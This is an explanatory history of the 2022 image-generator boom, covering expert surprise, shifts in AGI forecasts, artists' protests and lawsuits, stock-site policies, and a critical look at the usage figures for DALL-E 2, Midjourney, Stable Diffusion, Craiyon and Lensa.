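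People who followed the research were surprised too. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2022) wrote on 1 October, "This still feels crazy to me?" The jump looked discontinuous to him. He thought that diffusion had been improving and that classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect at each step, had then made the results possible. He was less surprised that so many generators appeared at once, because groups working on the same problem usually find the same ideas within months of each other. He guessed that the technology was about a third of the way up its growth curve, with at least two years of obvious improvements still to make.

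OpenAI's own researchers were surprised earlier. Aditya Ramesh, who invented DALL-E and co-invented DALL-E 2, told VentureBeat (2023) that he had always known the technology would become useful to consumers, "but I was still surprised by how quickly". He said that when his colleague Alex Nichol first tried classifier-free guidance, while they were developing GLIDE, "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement in the results". Ramesh had thought DALL-E 2 would be just an update. His account is weaker evidence than a note from 2021 would be, because he gave it on the second anniversary of the first DALL-E, nine months after the launch of DALL-E 2, which his employer was selling. Still, it fits the preference tests, in which the big gain came with GLIDE.

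Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that diffusion was "a breakthrough that most of us working in the area did not see". She had little reason to flatter OpenAI, since in the same email she accused such systems of "essentially stealing artists' concepts", and people rarely make up admissions like this one. By April 2022 the main papers on diffusion had been public for between four months and almost two years, so if she was right about "most of us", many specialists either had not read them or had not realized what they implied.

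Hardly anyone said how many years earlier than expected the generators had arrived. One exception was Andrew Wyatt, head of the clothing-design platform Cala, who told Tech Brew's *A breakout year for AI art brings as many questions as answers* (2022) in December that he had thought AI-powered design and on-demand production were "about five to 10 years out". Wyatt had a commercial interest in telling an exciting story, since he had just built DALL-E 2 into Cala and weekly sign-ups from partners had risen from about 50 to about 370. The writer Andy Baio, a former chief technology officer of Kickstarter, had less to gain. He called the field a "morass" of legal and ethical dilemmas, but said he could hardly think of anything in his more than 20 years in technology that had developed so much in so short a time.

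### People who said they had expected it

In an online discussion in April 2022, one commenter wrote that the quality of DALL-E 2's images should surprise nobody. But the commenter thought the attitude of the public and of governments might change, because people think of art as especially hard for computers. The commenter did not cite any earlier forecast.

That spring, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, went further, saying of staff at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, "They totally called all this stuff." The comment was in a thread called *New multi-modal DeepMind model fusing Chinchilla*, about Flamingo, a DeepMind system that answers questions about pictures but does not draw them. Some participants were alarmed, and one joked that progress would surely slow down "any time now". Another suggested that Flamingo might be mostly in line with expectations,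 and the commenter agreed that the previous two years had gone about as people expected.

The commenter offered little evidence for this, listing sources from memory because they had none to hand. They mentioned something Jared Kaplan may have said when taking questions about his scaling paper, remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI and perhaps Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and a 2009 blog post by Shane Legg, also of DeepMind. They gave a date only for the blog post. As the commenter recalled, all of these were predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive in the second half of the 2020s. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 must expect fast progress before then, but could still expect convincing generated pictures in 2022, 2024 or 2026.

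The commenter also credited some people who had longer timelines with predicting the progress, naming Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. But Cotra revised her forecast that August, partly because progress was faster than she had expected.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, made the most specific claim to have foreseen the advance. "It has been clear for years that this future was coming fast," he told VentureBeat. He recalled telling a journalist in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any image and have AI produce it, for example Donald Trump smirking as he took a bribe from Putin. If the journalist printed the remark, it would be a better forecast than any of those on LessWrong, because it specifies the ability and a rough date. But the VentureBeat article doesn't identify the journalist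 or the publication, and Clune was speaking after the event.

The investor Nathan Benaich told the same reporter that GANs and related work from 2014 to 2016 had already shown where things were heading. He may well have seen it that way, but none of the eight predictions that he and Ian Hogarth published in October 2021 was about generating images.

Gwern, the online writer who later judged Scott Alexander's bet, had satirised this kind of hindsight about language models. He wrote that results that startled people when GPT-3 appeared had become "boringly obvious" a year and a half later, as though nobody could ever have doubted them. His satire is not survey evidence, but it describes a real difficulty with the claims made after April 2022, because people who had expected the pictures and people who quickly got used to them would say much the same thing.

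### Did anyone change a forecast?

Two well-documented forecasts changed in 2022, both about AI in general. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate for when the first AGI would arrive moved six years earlier, to 2036, in the days around DALL-E 2's launch. New Savanna (2022), a blog whose writer mockingly called the date "the apocalypse", later recorded it moving from November 2032 to February 2032 overnight on 19–20 April.

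Commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) were unsure how to interpret the drop. The median forecast had risen from 2032 in 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, so April's fall partly reversed that increase. The number of forecasters had also grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and newcomers can move a median a long way even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if five people expect AGI in 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2055, two newcomers who both say 2030 would move the median from 2045 to 2040. One commenter couldn't tell whether April's fall reflected a thoughtful response to new research or "panic and following the crowd".

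It is even harder to attribute the fall to image generators. Google's large language model PaLM came out in the same week as DALL-E 2. Laboratories tend to announce results around conference deadlines, and a participant in one of the April discussions thought this made observers panic for a week and then relax for months. In a later discussion, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a commenter looking at the whole curve placed the start of the fall around December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2 appeared, and could think of nothing important that had happened then.

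Cotra's revision is easier to interpret because she gave reasons. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to cause very large economic and social changes, would arrive. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54. Her median date moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the same day in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

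This threefold rise came partly from Cotra rethinking the question. She had decided that AI would count as transformative at a lower level of ability than she had assumed, and that developers might reach that level by training systems on short tasks. Her third reason was fast progress, and the example Roose reported was systems like GPT-3, which write text. Because his column opened with DALL-E 2, a reader could easily have linked it to Cotra's numbers, which came much later. The two surveys of AI researchers that Alexander compared don't help here, since neither included a question about generating pictures from captions.

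### Beautiful pictures and general intelligence

OpenAI's leaders connected DALL-E 2 with AGI from the start. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, told Kahn that it was an important step towards AGI. He argued that a general intelligence would need to link words with images, and that DALL-E 2 was an attempt to build that kind of understanding. According to Marcus, Altman wrote on Twitter 45 minutes after the announcement that AGI was going to be "wild".

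Gary Marcus, who had published an essay on deep learning's "wall" four weeks earlier, disagreed within days. In a tweet dated 9 April, reproduced on the wiki page *Gary Marcus*, he wrote, "The images are beautiful, but no match for the precision of language." He thought DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a phrase from its parts and their arrangement, and that there would be "No AGI without it." Marcus and colleagues published their tests of DALL-E 2 later that month.

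By early June Marcus was comparing the excitement to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his master for a sign to stop stamping. As a psychologist, Marcus had learned that any one result usually has several explanations and that the less colourful one is often right. He had a reputation at stake, since deep-learning enthusiasts were teasing him that the field was "smashing a wall". But he had said before the launch that neural networks were bad at relations between parts, so he didn't invent the objection to explain away the pictures.

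*How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective replying to Marcus, acknowledged DALL-E 2's failures but argued that they mattered little. Driverless cars have to cope with rare situations, it argued, but a picture generator that fails on a strange prompt does no harm, and DALL-E 2's output was "insanely good". This is a sound reply to anyone who thought the tool useless, but Marcus was asking whether a program that draws well has understood the prompt.

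Alexander and Marcus came closer to the real disagreement in June 2022, when they argued about language models. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander took this improvement as a sign that it was going away.

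Newton, who had no stake in the argument over AGI, took a position in between. He wrote in Platformer that the pictures were "nothing more than probabilistic guesses" and that it seemed wrong to call them creative, yet they affected him as something truly creative would. Quartz's *The best examples of DALL-E 2's strange, beautiful AI art* said drily that $2 billion and seven years of research for the good of humanity had produced, among other things, "a really excellent picture of an astronaut riding a horse".

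### Public attention

Some observers found the public attention more remarkable than the pictures themselves. Companies had worked on generative AI for years, but Griffith and Metz later wrote in the New York Times report *A New Area of AI Booms* that it "did not capture the public's attention" until OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2 in the spring. Jack Clark, a co-chair of Stanford's annual AI Index, told Roose that only insiders used to notice progress, but now laypeople could see it too. Ramesh thought pictures had this effect because watching a network cope with something new is "a lot more visceral" when it draws than when it writes.

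Irpan saw text-to-image generation go from a topic some people discussed to one everyone discussed, and saw the novelty wear off almost as fast. People were already complaining that a film poster looked like DALL-E's work. Luke Miller, a product manager at OpenAI, was more cheerful about its popularity in October, when his 14-year-old niece kept sending him pictures of robot kittens.

In *Generative AI Isn't Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster*, published in The Daily Beast on 17 December, Weiss-Blatt (2022) called the excitement about AI "a rehash of previous AI hype cycles". She traced it to the Google engineer who had claimed in June that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, so on her account it did not begin with image generators. She and the Times reporters may both be partly right, because they were describing different kinds of attention, the use of the generators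 by millions of people and the press interest in a machine that might be conscious.

### Which jobs would change first

The best-known expression of surprise about which jobs AI would affect first is Sam Altman's launch-day post, *DALL•E 2*. He wrote that a decade earlier "the conventional wisdom was that AI would first impact physical labor", then cognitive labour, and perhaps one day creative work. Now it looked as if things would go "in the opposite order", which he took as a reminder that predictions about AI are very hard to make.

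Altman compared DALL-E 2 with Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. He said Copilot made programmers more productive but was "very far" from writing a full program, whereas DALL-E 2 could produce a "complete work" by itself. He expected AI to create many jobs and improve others, but thought it would also make some "not very relevant".

Altman was launching a product, and a warning that it may disrupt the labour market also advertises how good it is. But the warning could equally have annoyed the illustrators he hoped would use it, so it's unclear which way his commercial interest pushed him. He had little evidence. DALL-E 2 had been out for a few hours, was available to a few hundred people, and had shown only that a computer could do one kind of creative work sooner than many had thought. His reversed order also had office work changing before manual work, and DALL-E 2 had no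 bearing on that. He also didn't mention that in 2014 he had said computers were nowhere near good at creative tasks.

Roose made the same argument that October in The New York Times' *A.I.-Generated Art Is Already Transforming Creative Work* (2022). He wrote that Silicon Valley futurists had long said robots would replace truck drivers, cashiers and warehouse workers but not artists and writers, and then "A.I. entered the creative class." He added that it was too early to tell whether illustrators would lose work.

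The five professionals he interviewed support the cautious part of this claim better than the dramatic part. Collin Waldoch, who makes a daily rhyming game, had planned to hire artists at $50 to $60 a picture but used generators for a few cents instead. He said he could not have afforded the artists anyway. Sarah Drummond, a service designer in London, replaced hours of rough sketching with about 15 seconds of typing, but would still hire someone for the final version. Jason Carmel, an advertising executive, doubted that the tools would speed up his agency much, because writing good prompts was "a time suck". All five needed pictures and had found a cheaper source of them, and none was an illustrator.

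To explain the change, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in November that creative work often has no "strict correctness constraints", so a program can be useful without being exactly right (a16z, 2022). In 2015, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne had started from nearly the same fact and concluded that creative work would be hard to automate. An open brief is hard to turn into rules, but a network that learns from examples can satisfy it in many ways.

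The investors then predicted that programmers would fill their apps with generated art well before artists could build apps without programmers, the same order Altman had inferred from Copilot. They stood to profit from start-ups that would generate the art, but they admitted that it was hard to be confident in any prediction because the field was moving so fast.

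## How did artists and illustrators react in 2022?

Many working artists were angry about the generators, unlike the professionals Kevin Roose interviewed in October. Few had used one at first, because OpenAI let hardly any artists try DALL-E 2 in the spring. The public disputes began in August, when Midjourney had been open for a month and anyone could download Stable Diffusion.

### Jason Allen's prize at the Colorado State Fair

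Roose (2022) reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* that Jason Allen, 39, ran a tabletop game company in Colorado. He commissioned artists for the games and was curious how image generators would compare. That summer he was invited to a chat server where people were testing Midjourney, and he made hundreds of pictures. He had a local shop print one on canvas and entered it in the Colorado State Fair's contest for emerging digital artists under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won the blue ribbon and $300.

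Allen posted a photograph of the winning picture to Midjourney's server, and it soon reached Twitter, where artists accused him of something close to cheating. The rules permitted his entry, since the category allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology. Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state department that oversees the fair, said he had properly disclosed the program. The two judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but both later told her they would have given him the prize anyway.

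The judges did not know that Allen's picture was made with AI, so the contest was an accidental blind test, which the picture passed. But it tested only one picture, which Allen had picked from hundreds, against the other entries at a state fair. The judges would also have found it awkward to tell the organisers that they regretted their choice.

### Greg Rutkowski's name

Two weeks later MIT Technology Review published *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), about Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator who paints fantasy scenes in a classical style for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Stable Diffusion had been public for less than four weeks. On Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts, people had used Rutkowski's name about 93,000 times. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about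 2,000 prompts or fewer.

Rutkowski was prolific, and many of his pictures were online in good quality. Disco Diffusion, one of the notebooks of 2021, had included his name in an example prompt. He had also added English descriptions to his pictures, which help people who use screen readers. LAION built its training collections from this kind of text, so his descriptions became captions for training image generators. Many of the people who typed his name were probably using it, like "trending on artstation", as a quick way to ask for something polished rather than for his style in particular.

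At first Rutkowski was surprised and thought the attention might bring him new admirers. Then he searched for his name to see whether someone had published a piece of his, and found pictures under his name that he had not made. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he asked. He did not blame the people using his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment". Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that Rutkowski joined other artists that autumn in asking Stability AI to remove their work from its models, and that somebody later built a generator for his style.

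### A model trained on Hollie Mengert's drawings

Stable Diffusion could imitate Rutkowski because its training data contained plenty of his work. It could not do the same for most illustrators until DreamBooth arrived. Google announced DreamBooth on 26 August but released no code, citing the risk of misuse. Eleven days later an engineer at Amazon's cloud business published a version for Stable Diffusion. DreamBooth trains a finished generator further on a few pictures and ties them to a chosen phrase. The generator already knows what a princess or a forest looks like, so it only has to learn the look of the new pictures.

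In November, *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) described the case of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. Friends and fans had written to tell her that a Reddit user had trained Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the resulting model publicly. Adding "holliemengert artstyle" to a prompt produced pictures in a style resembling hers. The user, Ogbogu Kalu, was an engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comic books. He had not known Mengert's work until he helped another user who was struggling to imitate it. The training took about two and a half hours and cost him less than $2.

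Mengert told Baio that it "felt invasive" and that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She could not have given permission for all of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them.

Kalu thought he had acted legally. He argued that nobody can copyright a style, and that a 4-gigabyte model cannot contain the 100 terabytes of pictures it was trained on. The second argument is correct for Stable Diffusion as a whole. Its 4 gigabytes come to less than seven bytes for each of the 600 million images in its training set, so it can't store them all, though it could store a few. But the argument doesn't apply to Kalu's own model, which had ample room for the 32 illustrations he trained it on.

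When Baio asked whether an artist should have any say, Kalu conceded that this case was different, because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing that Mengert was unhappy, he took her name off the model and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic book artist James Daly III.

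### The ArtStation protest

Many game and film artists keep their portfolios on ArtStation, whose name hobbyists had been adding to prompts since 2021. In early December 2022, generated pictures began to appear among the site's popular work.

Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) traces the ArtStation protest to the illustrator Nicholas Kole. He noticed that a "No AI" sign, drawn by the illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov and posted by the costume designer Imogen Chayes, was slipping down the page while an AI picture did well. On 13 December he posted the same sign and invited others to join in. Copies soon filled the site and trended there for a few days.

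The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) counted hundreds of participants in the first two days of the ArtStation protest, and Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported thousands of uploads within a week. ArtStation claimed more than three million users, so several thousand protesters would be roughly one in a thousand. That is a large turnout for a protest with a day's notice, but it doesn't show what the other users thought.

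ArtStation refused to ban AI-generated pictures, saying it did not want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization". Kole called this first response "inadequate and evasive". Moderators took down the protest signs, and users put up new ones, some marked "Round Two". By 16 December the site had a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to withhold their work from AI training. They had to tag each picture separately, and untagged pictures stayed available for training.

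The tag could do little about the generators that had provoked the protest. Basic Income Today's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* pointed out that developers had finished training them long before. The tag also covered only the copies of an artist's work on ArtStation. Baio had found that a large share of the 12 million Stable Diffusion training images he examined came from sites such as Pinterest, where people post other people's pictures.

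### What websites and stock agencies did

| Organisation | Rule adopted in 2022 | Generated pictures | Members' pictures as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newgrounds, Fur Affinity | By September | Restricted or banned | |
| PurplePort | 14 September | Banned | |
| Getty Images | September | Banned | |
| Pixiv | October | Allowed with a label | |
| Shutterstock | 25 October | Only those made with its own DALL-E tool | Licensed to OpenAI, with a fund to pay contributors |
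| DeviantArt | November | Allowed | Withheld by default, after complaints |
| ArtStation | December | Allowed | Available unless the artist adds a tag |

The organisations gave different reasons for their bans. Russ Freeman, the head of PurplePort, a small site for photographers and models, called generated pictures "an incredible breakthrough" but thought they contained too little human input to belong on the site. Getty Images, one of the largest sellers of stock photographs, had legal concerns. Its announcement, printed in Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*, cited "open questions" about who owns the output and "unaddressed rights issues" in the training pictures. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, said the ban affected very few images already on the site.

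Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* (2022) concluded that Getty's concerns were almost entirely legal and had little to do with the quality or number of the images. Getty's later conduct fits that reading. A year later it launched its own generator, built with the chip company Nvidia, and promised to cover commercial customers against legal claims (Fortune, 2023).

Shutterstock, a rival agency, decided to sell generated pictures. It announced that it would build OpenAI's generator into its website and set up a fund to pay artists whose work had helped to train AI models (Shutterstock, 2022). Zimbabwe Independent's *Shutterstock will start selling AI-generated stock imagery with help from OpenAI* noted that the agency was also banning pictures made with other generators. In Shutterstock's announcement, OpenAI called the data it had licensed from the agency "critical to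 the training of DALL-E". According to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images*, that licence dated from 2021, and the people who had made the pictures were apparently neither told nor offered a share at the time.

DeviantArt, one of the oldest sites for sharing art, released its own image generator in November. At first, members who didn't want AI developers to train on their pictures had to opt out. After an outcry, the company reversed the default within a day.

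None of this helped artists whose pictures were already in a training collection. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, two artists in Berlin, built a website called Have I Been Trained, where people could search LAION-5B for their own work, but getting that work removed was harder. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband Steve's career as a painter, told MIT Technology Review that Stability AI had "neither acknowledged nor answered" her request. The company's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, advised artists to write to LAION instead.

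### Consent, style, commissions and skill

Artists made several different complaints, and a remedy for one would often do nothing for another.

Some artists objected that developers had trained the generators on their work without asking. The filmmaker and artist David O'Reilly wrote that illustrators and photographers who had shared their work online "never asked to be included in a proprietary learning model". Karla Ortiz, an illustrator in San Francisco who had found her own pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, proposed that developers train on public domain images and make agreements with museums and artists.

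Readers of Baio's article argued about this in the comments. One asked how training differed from a person looking at pictures and then making something inspired by them. Another replied that people cannot help learning from what they see, whereas a developer chooses to collect pictures to build a product that could not be built without them. The second reader made the stronger case on whether the pictures were valuable to developers, but using them was not necessarily wrong. Asking permission would also help artists less than it might seem, because they often don't hold the rights. OpenAI had a licence for Shutterstock's pictures, for example, and the photographers learned of it a year later.

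In the two best-known cases, living artists who objected to imitation of their style objected largely to the use of their names. Mengert did not think that Kalu's model drew like her. She said it had picked up colours, shapes and brush textures, "the most surface-level area of art", but not the expressive, likeable characters that got her hired. The use of her name bothered her most. Rutkowski worried that nobody would be able to find his real pictures among the ones that carried his name. Kalu's point that nobody can own a style may be legally correct, but it does not address either artist's complaint. Renaming the model partly addressed Mengert's.

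Artists more often said they feared losing commissions than that they had lost any. "This thing wants our jobs," the digital artist RJ Palmer wrote on Twitter in August, and Rutkowski said the generators were starting to look like a threat to his career and those of many other artists. Neither they nor Mengert or Kole described a particular job lost to a generator, but Stable Diffusion had been public for only about four months by the end of the year. Getting artists' consent would not remove the threat, because a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would compete with illustrators just as hard. Getty and Shutterstock both later offered such generators, with legal concerns in mind.

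Kole cared most about skill. When people draw, he said, "each mark is made with an intention", and even commercial work is a careful attempt to reach an audience. He expected the world to fill up with "meaningless, regurgitative cardboard cutouts". Suzanne Helmigh, art director at a games company, considered taking her work offline if it was only good for feeding into a machine. Even if the generated pictures are as poor as Kole said, artists could lose jobs to them if clients will accept worse pictures for far less money.

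These people had spoken out online or agreed to talk to a reporter. Their remarks are good evidence of what the objections were, but not of how many artists shared them, because newspapers and protests attract people with strong views. An illustrator who tried Midjourney and had no strong opinion of it would not have appeared in either.

### Artists who welcomed the generators

Some artists defended Allen, saying that using a generator was no different from using Photoshop and that finding the right prompt still took creativity. Allen told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." He also said he sympathised with artists who feared for their work, but that they should be angry at companies that replaced them, not at individuals who used the tools.

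Some people argued that painters had once felt the same way about cameras. Roose recalled that Charles Baudelaire had called photography art's "most mortal enemy", and Aaron Hertzmann had drawn the same comparison in 2018, when generators were much weaker. Critics replied that making a generator, unlike making earlier tools such as the camera, requires huge numbers of existing artworks. The comparison with photography is therefore a fair answer to Kole's worry about skill, and perhaps to Palmer's about jobs, but not to O'Reilly's about consent.

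Herndon objected to how developers gathered the data but still wanted to work with the technology. For the Whitney Museum's *xhairymutantx* (2024), she offered the public an AI model that made pictures of a figure with very long red hair. The project tagged every picture "Holly Herndon" in the hope that future generators would train on them. Unlike Mengert, who had wanted her name out of a model that somebody else controlled, Herndon was trying to decide what the models would learn about hers.

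Artists who had worked with GANs had less reason to be excited by a polished picture. Mario Klingemann had said in 2019 that the hard part was knowing what to do with all the images. For an artist with that view, the generators of 2022 only added more images, and these had less of the strangeness that made the earlier ones appealing.

### What artists were surprised by

Allen, who bought work from illustrators but was not one himself, was amazed by the quality. "I couldn't believe what I was seeing," he said, and felt that "some otherworldly force was involved". Mengert, who could judge the drawing as a professional, was unimpressed by the part she cared about.

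The speed also struck people. Rutkowski asked what the internet would look like in a year, and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen wrote on the last day of 2022 that the generators had "exploded onto the scene this year" (Andersen (2022), in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It*). Neither remark shows when they had expected such tools, or whether they had thought about it at all.

Artists wrote and spoke most specifically about their surprise at where the training data came from. Mengert learned from an email that a model had been trained on her work. Ortiz found her work in a dataset, and MIT Technology Review reported that other artists were startled by how popular their work had become in prompts. Some of this had been public since 2021, but illustrators had no particular reason to read machine-learning papers or hobbyists' chat servers.

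Earlier forecasts would not have warned artists. Frey and Osborne had not expected data to let computers do creative work, but image generators learned to make pictures from data, much of it artists' own work.

### The lawsuits

Andersen, Ortiz and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023, and Runway is now also a defendant. The copyright claims stand against all four companies, but the case had not reached trial by late 2026. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September the judge moved the main hearing from November 2026 to 29 September 2027 and wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays. Getty sued Stability AI in both Britain and the United States. In the American case it claimed up to $150,000 for each infringed work, which Fortune calculated could in theory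 reach $1.8 trillion for 12 million works. The British case went to trial first, but it did not settle whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful. Stability AI did not deny copying them, but its witnesses testified that the training took place on servers outside the country, and Getty dropped its claim over training, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright argument, that the model itself was an infringing copy. It found only a few trade mark infringements, in early pictures that reproduced Getty's watermark, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The judge let Getty appeal on the copyright point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, due in late 2026.

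## How fast did the public take up the tools?

While illustrators were protesting, millions of other people were making pictures with the generators. It is hard to say how many, because almost every count from 2022 comes from a developer with something to sell or money to raise, and the counts measure different things. A "user" could be someone who had registered, joined a chat server or made a picture that day.

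### The counts

OpenAI published its usage figures in announcements such as *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Stability AI (2022) gave its own in a press release about raising $101 million, and Bloomberg's *Digital Media Firm Stability AI Raises Funds at $1 Billion Value* quoted a much larger figure from the company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO* reported rough numbers from David Holz, and Discord, which hosts Midjourney's server, later gave a member count. Craiyon's figures come from its creator, the engineer Boris Dayma, who spoke to CNN, and from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

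The fifth tool, Lensa, is a phone app from Prisma Labs. In November 2022 it added "Magic Avatars", which used Stable Diffusion to turn 10 to 20 photographs of the user into portraits in styles such as fantasy and anime. PetaPixel's *Photo Editing App Soars to Top of Apple Charts* (2022) and *AI Photo Editing Apps Now Dominate the Apple Charts* (2022) reported download estimates from Sensor Tower, an analytics firm. Statista, a data company, gives monthly totals.

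| Tool | Date | Count | Who stated it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 18 May 2022 | Over 3 million images since 6 April | Jang, for OpenAI | None known |
| | June 2022 | "Low thousands" of people with access | OpenAI, to Platformer | None known |
| | 20 July 2022 | 1 million invitations planned | OpenAI | None known |
| | Early September 2022 | Over 1 million users | OpenAI, reported by The Decoder | None known |
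| | 28 September 2022 | Over 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day | OpenAI | None known |
| | 3 November 2022 | Over 3 million users, over 4 million images a day | OpenAI | None known |
| Craiyon | Summer 2022 | Up to 50,000 images a day | Hugging Face, reported by The Decoder | Conflicts with the next row |
| | Summer 2022 | About 5 million prompts a day | Dayma, to CNN | Conflicts with the row above |
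| Midjourney | Summer 2022 | Several hundred thousand customers, millions of images a day | Holz, reported by The Decoder | None known |
| | Summer 2022 | About 1 million users on the Discord server | The Decoder | Discord's limit was then about 1 million |
| | January 2023 | Over 9.5 million server members | Statista | Discord later gave over 10 million |
| Stable Diffusion | 17 October 2022 | Over 200,000 developers | Stability AI | None known |
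| | 17 October 2022 | Well over 1 million registered users of its DreamStudio website, over 170 million images | Stability AI | None known |
| | October 2022 | Over 10 million daily users "across all channels" | Mostaque, to Bloomberg | None known |
| Lensa | October 2022 | 219,000 downloads | Sensor Tower | Outside estimate |
| | 1–11 December 2022 | 12.6 million downloads | Sensor Tower | Outside estimate |
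| | December 2022 | Over 17 million people since the avatars appeared | Prisma Labs | Close to Sensor Tower's estimates |
| | December 2022 | 19.3 million downloads in the month | Statista | Outside estimate |
| | January 2023 | 1.4 million downloads in the month | Statista | Outside estimate |

### Pictures per person

Dividing OpenAI's images by its users gives the same answer on both dates:

28 September: 2,000,000 / 1,500,000 ≈ 1.3 images per user per day

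3 November: 4,000,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 1.3 images per user per day

DALL-E 2's users and pictures both doubled in five weeks, so it grew by reaching more people, while average use stayed the same. Each user made an average of 1.3 pictures a day, which is about ten prompts a month at four pictures a prompt. The free credits covered that, so the average user had no need to pay. With an average this low, many of the September users OpenAI described as "actively creating" had probably tried the generator a few times and stopped.

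The first users were much keener. The 3 million images that Jang reported in May come to about 71,000 a day. That is an average of nearly 180 per person each day if about 400 people had access throughout, or about 70 if 1,000 did. Willison (2022) wrote in *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text* that OpenAI allowed him 50 images a day and that he had usually used them up by lunch.

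If DreamStudio's count of 170 million images starts from Stable Diffusion's public release on 22 August, people made about 3 million images a day there, more than OpenAI reported for DALL-E 2 in late September. That is about two images a day for each of the 1.5 million DreamStudio users Mostaque claimed, a little higher than DALL-E 2's average.

### Which numbers to doubt

Mostaque's figure of 10 million daily users has the least evidence to support it. It would mean that other companies' apps and copies on people's own computers had more than five times as many users every day as DreamStudio had ever registered. This is possible, because anyone could run Stable Diffusion without telling Stability AI, but it also means Mostaque had no way of counting all the users.

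Each Craiyon prompt returned nine pictures, according to Down To Earth's *Behind the scenes of artifical intelligence model Craiyon*, so Dayma's 5 million prompts a day would make 45 million pictures, 900 times Hugging Face's figure. Hugging Face may have counted only the copy on its own site, or counted before the surge. Even if Dayma's figure was ten times too high, Craiyon was producing more pictures that summer than DALL-E 2 was in November. In that case, it was probably both the most-used generator of mid-2022 and the crudest. The Decoder called its pictures "very blurry" and more often nightmarish than dreamlike.

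Lensa's downloads are the best documented. Sensor Tower's estimates add up to 14.4 million between 20 November and 11 December, not far from the 17 million that Prisma Labs claimed later in December. Even these estimates changed. Sensor Tower first estimated 1.6 million downloads for all of November, then 1.8 million for the last eleven days of the month alone.

The claims about Lensa's income are less reliable. NPR's *A rocky past haunts the mysterious company* (2023) quotes a company official's estimate that Prisma Labs made more than $70 million from the app in November alone. The app had about two million downloads that month, so this would require an average of $35 per download, while avatar packs started at $3.99. *Lensa AI's Success Leads to AI Art Having a Big Moment* (Ariel, 2022) put the total at $25 million by mid-December, after app store fees. The official may have meant income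 from the whole boom, not just November.

### Why the tools spread

All of these tools were cheap, but people did not always choose the cheapest. Lensa charged $3.99 for 50 avatars, or about eight cents a picture. That was several times what DALL-E 2 and Midjourney charged, yet Lensa still reached the top of the App Store. Max Kreminski, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told NPR that Lensa combined an "approachable interface" with many people's wish to explore alternative versions of themselves. Its customers probably valued a picture of their own face more than a cheaper picture of something else.

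People did not need to know how to draw, and with Lensa they did not need to write a prompt. With other tools, some skill still helped. Xie and colleagues found that the length of a prompt was correlated with how highly people rated the picture. Oppenlaender writes that Stable Diffusion took more effort to prompt than Midjourney, and that users had to relearn how to prompt whenever a developer updated a model. By the end of the year the website PromptBase was selling prompts, according to *Synthetic Images Everywhere*. Still, a beginner could get something amusing at the first attempt, which was probably enough for most people.

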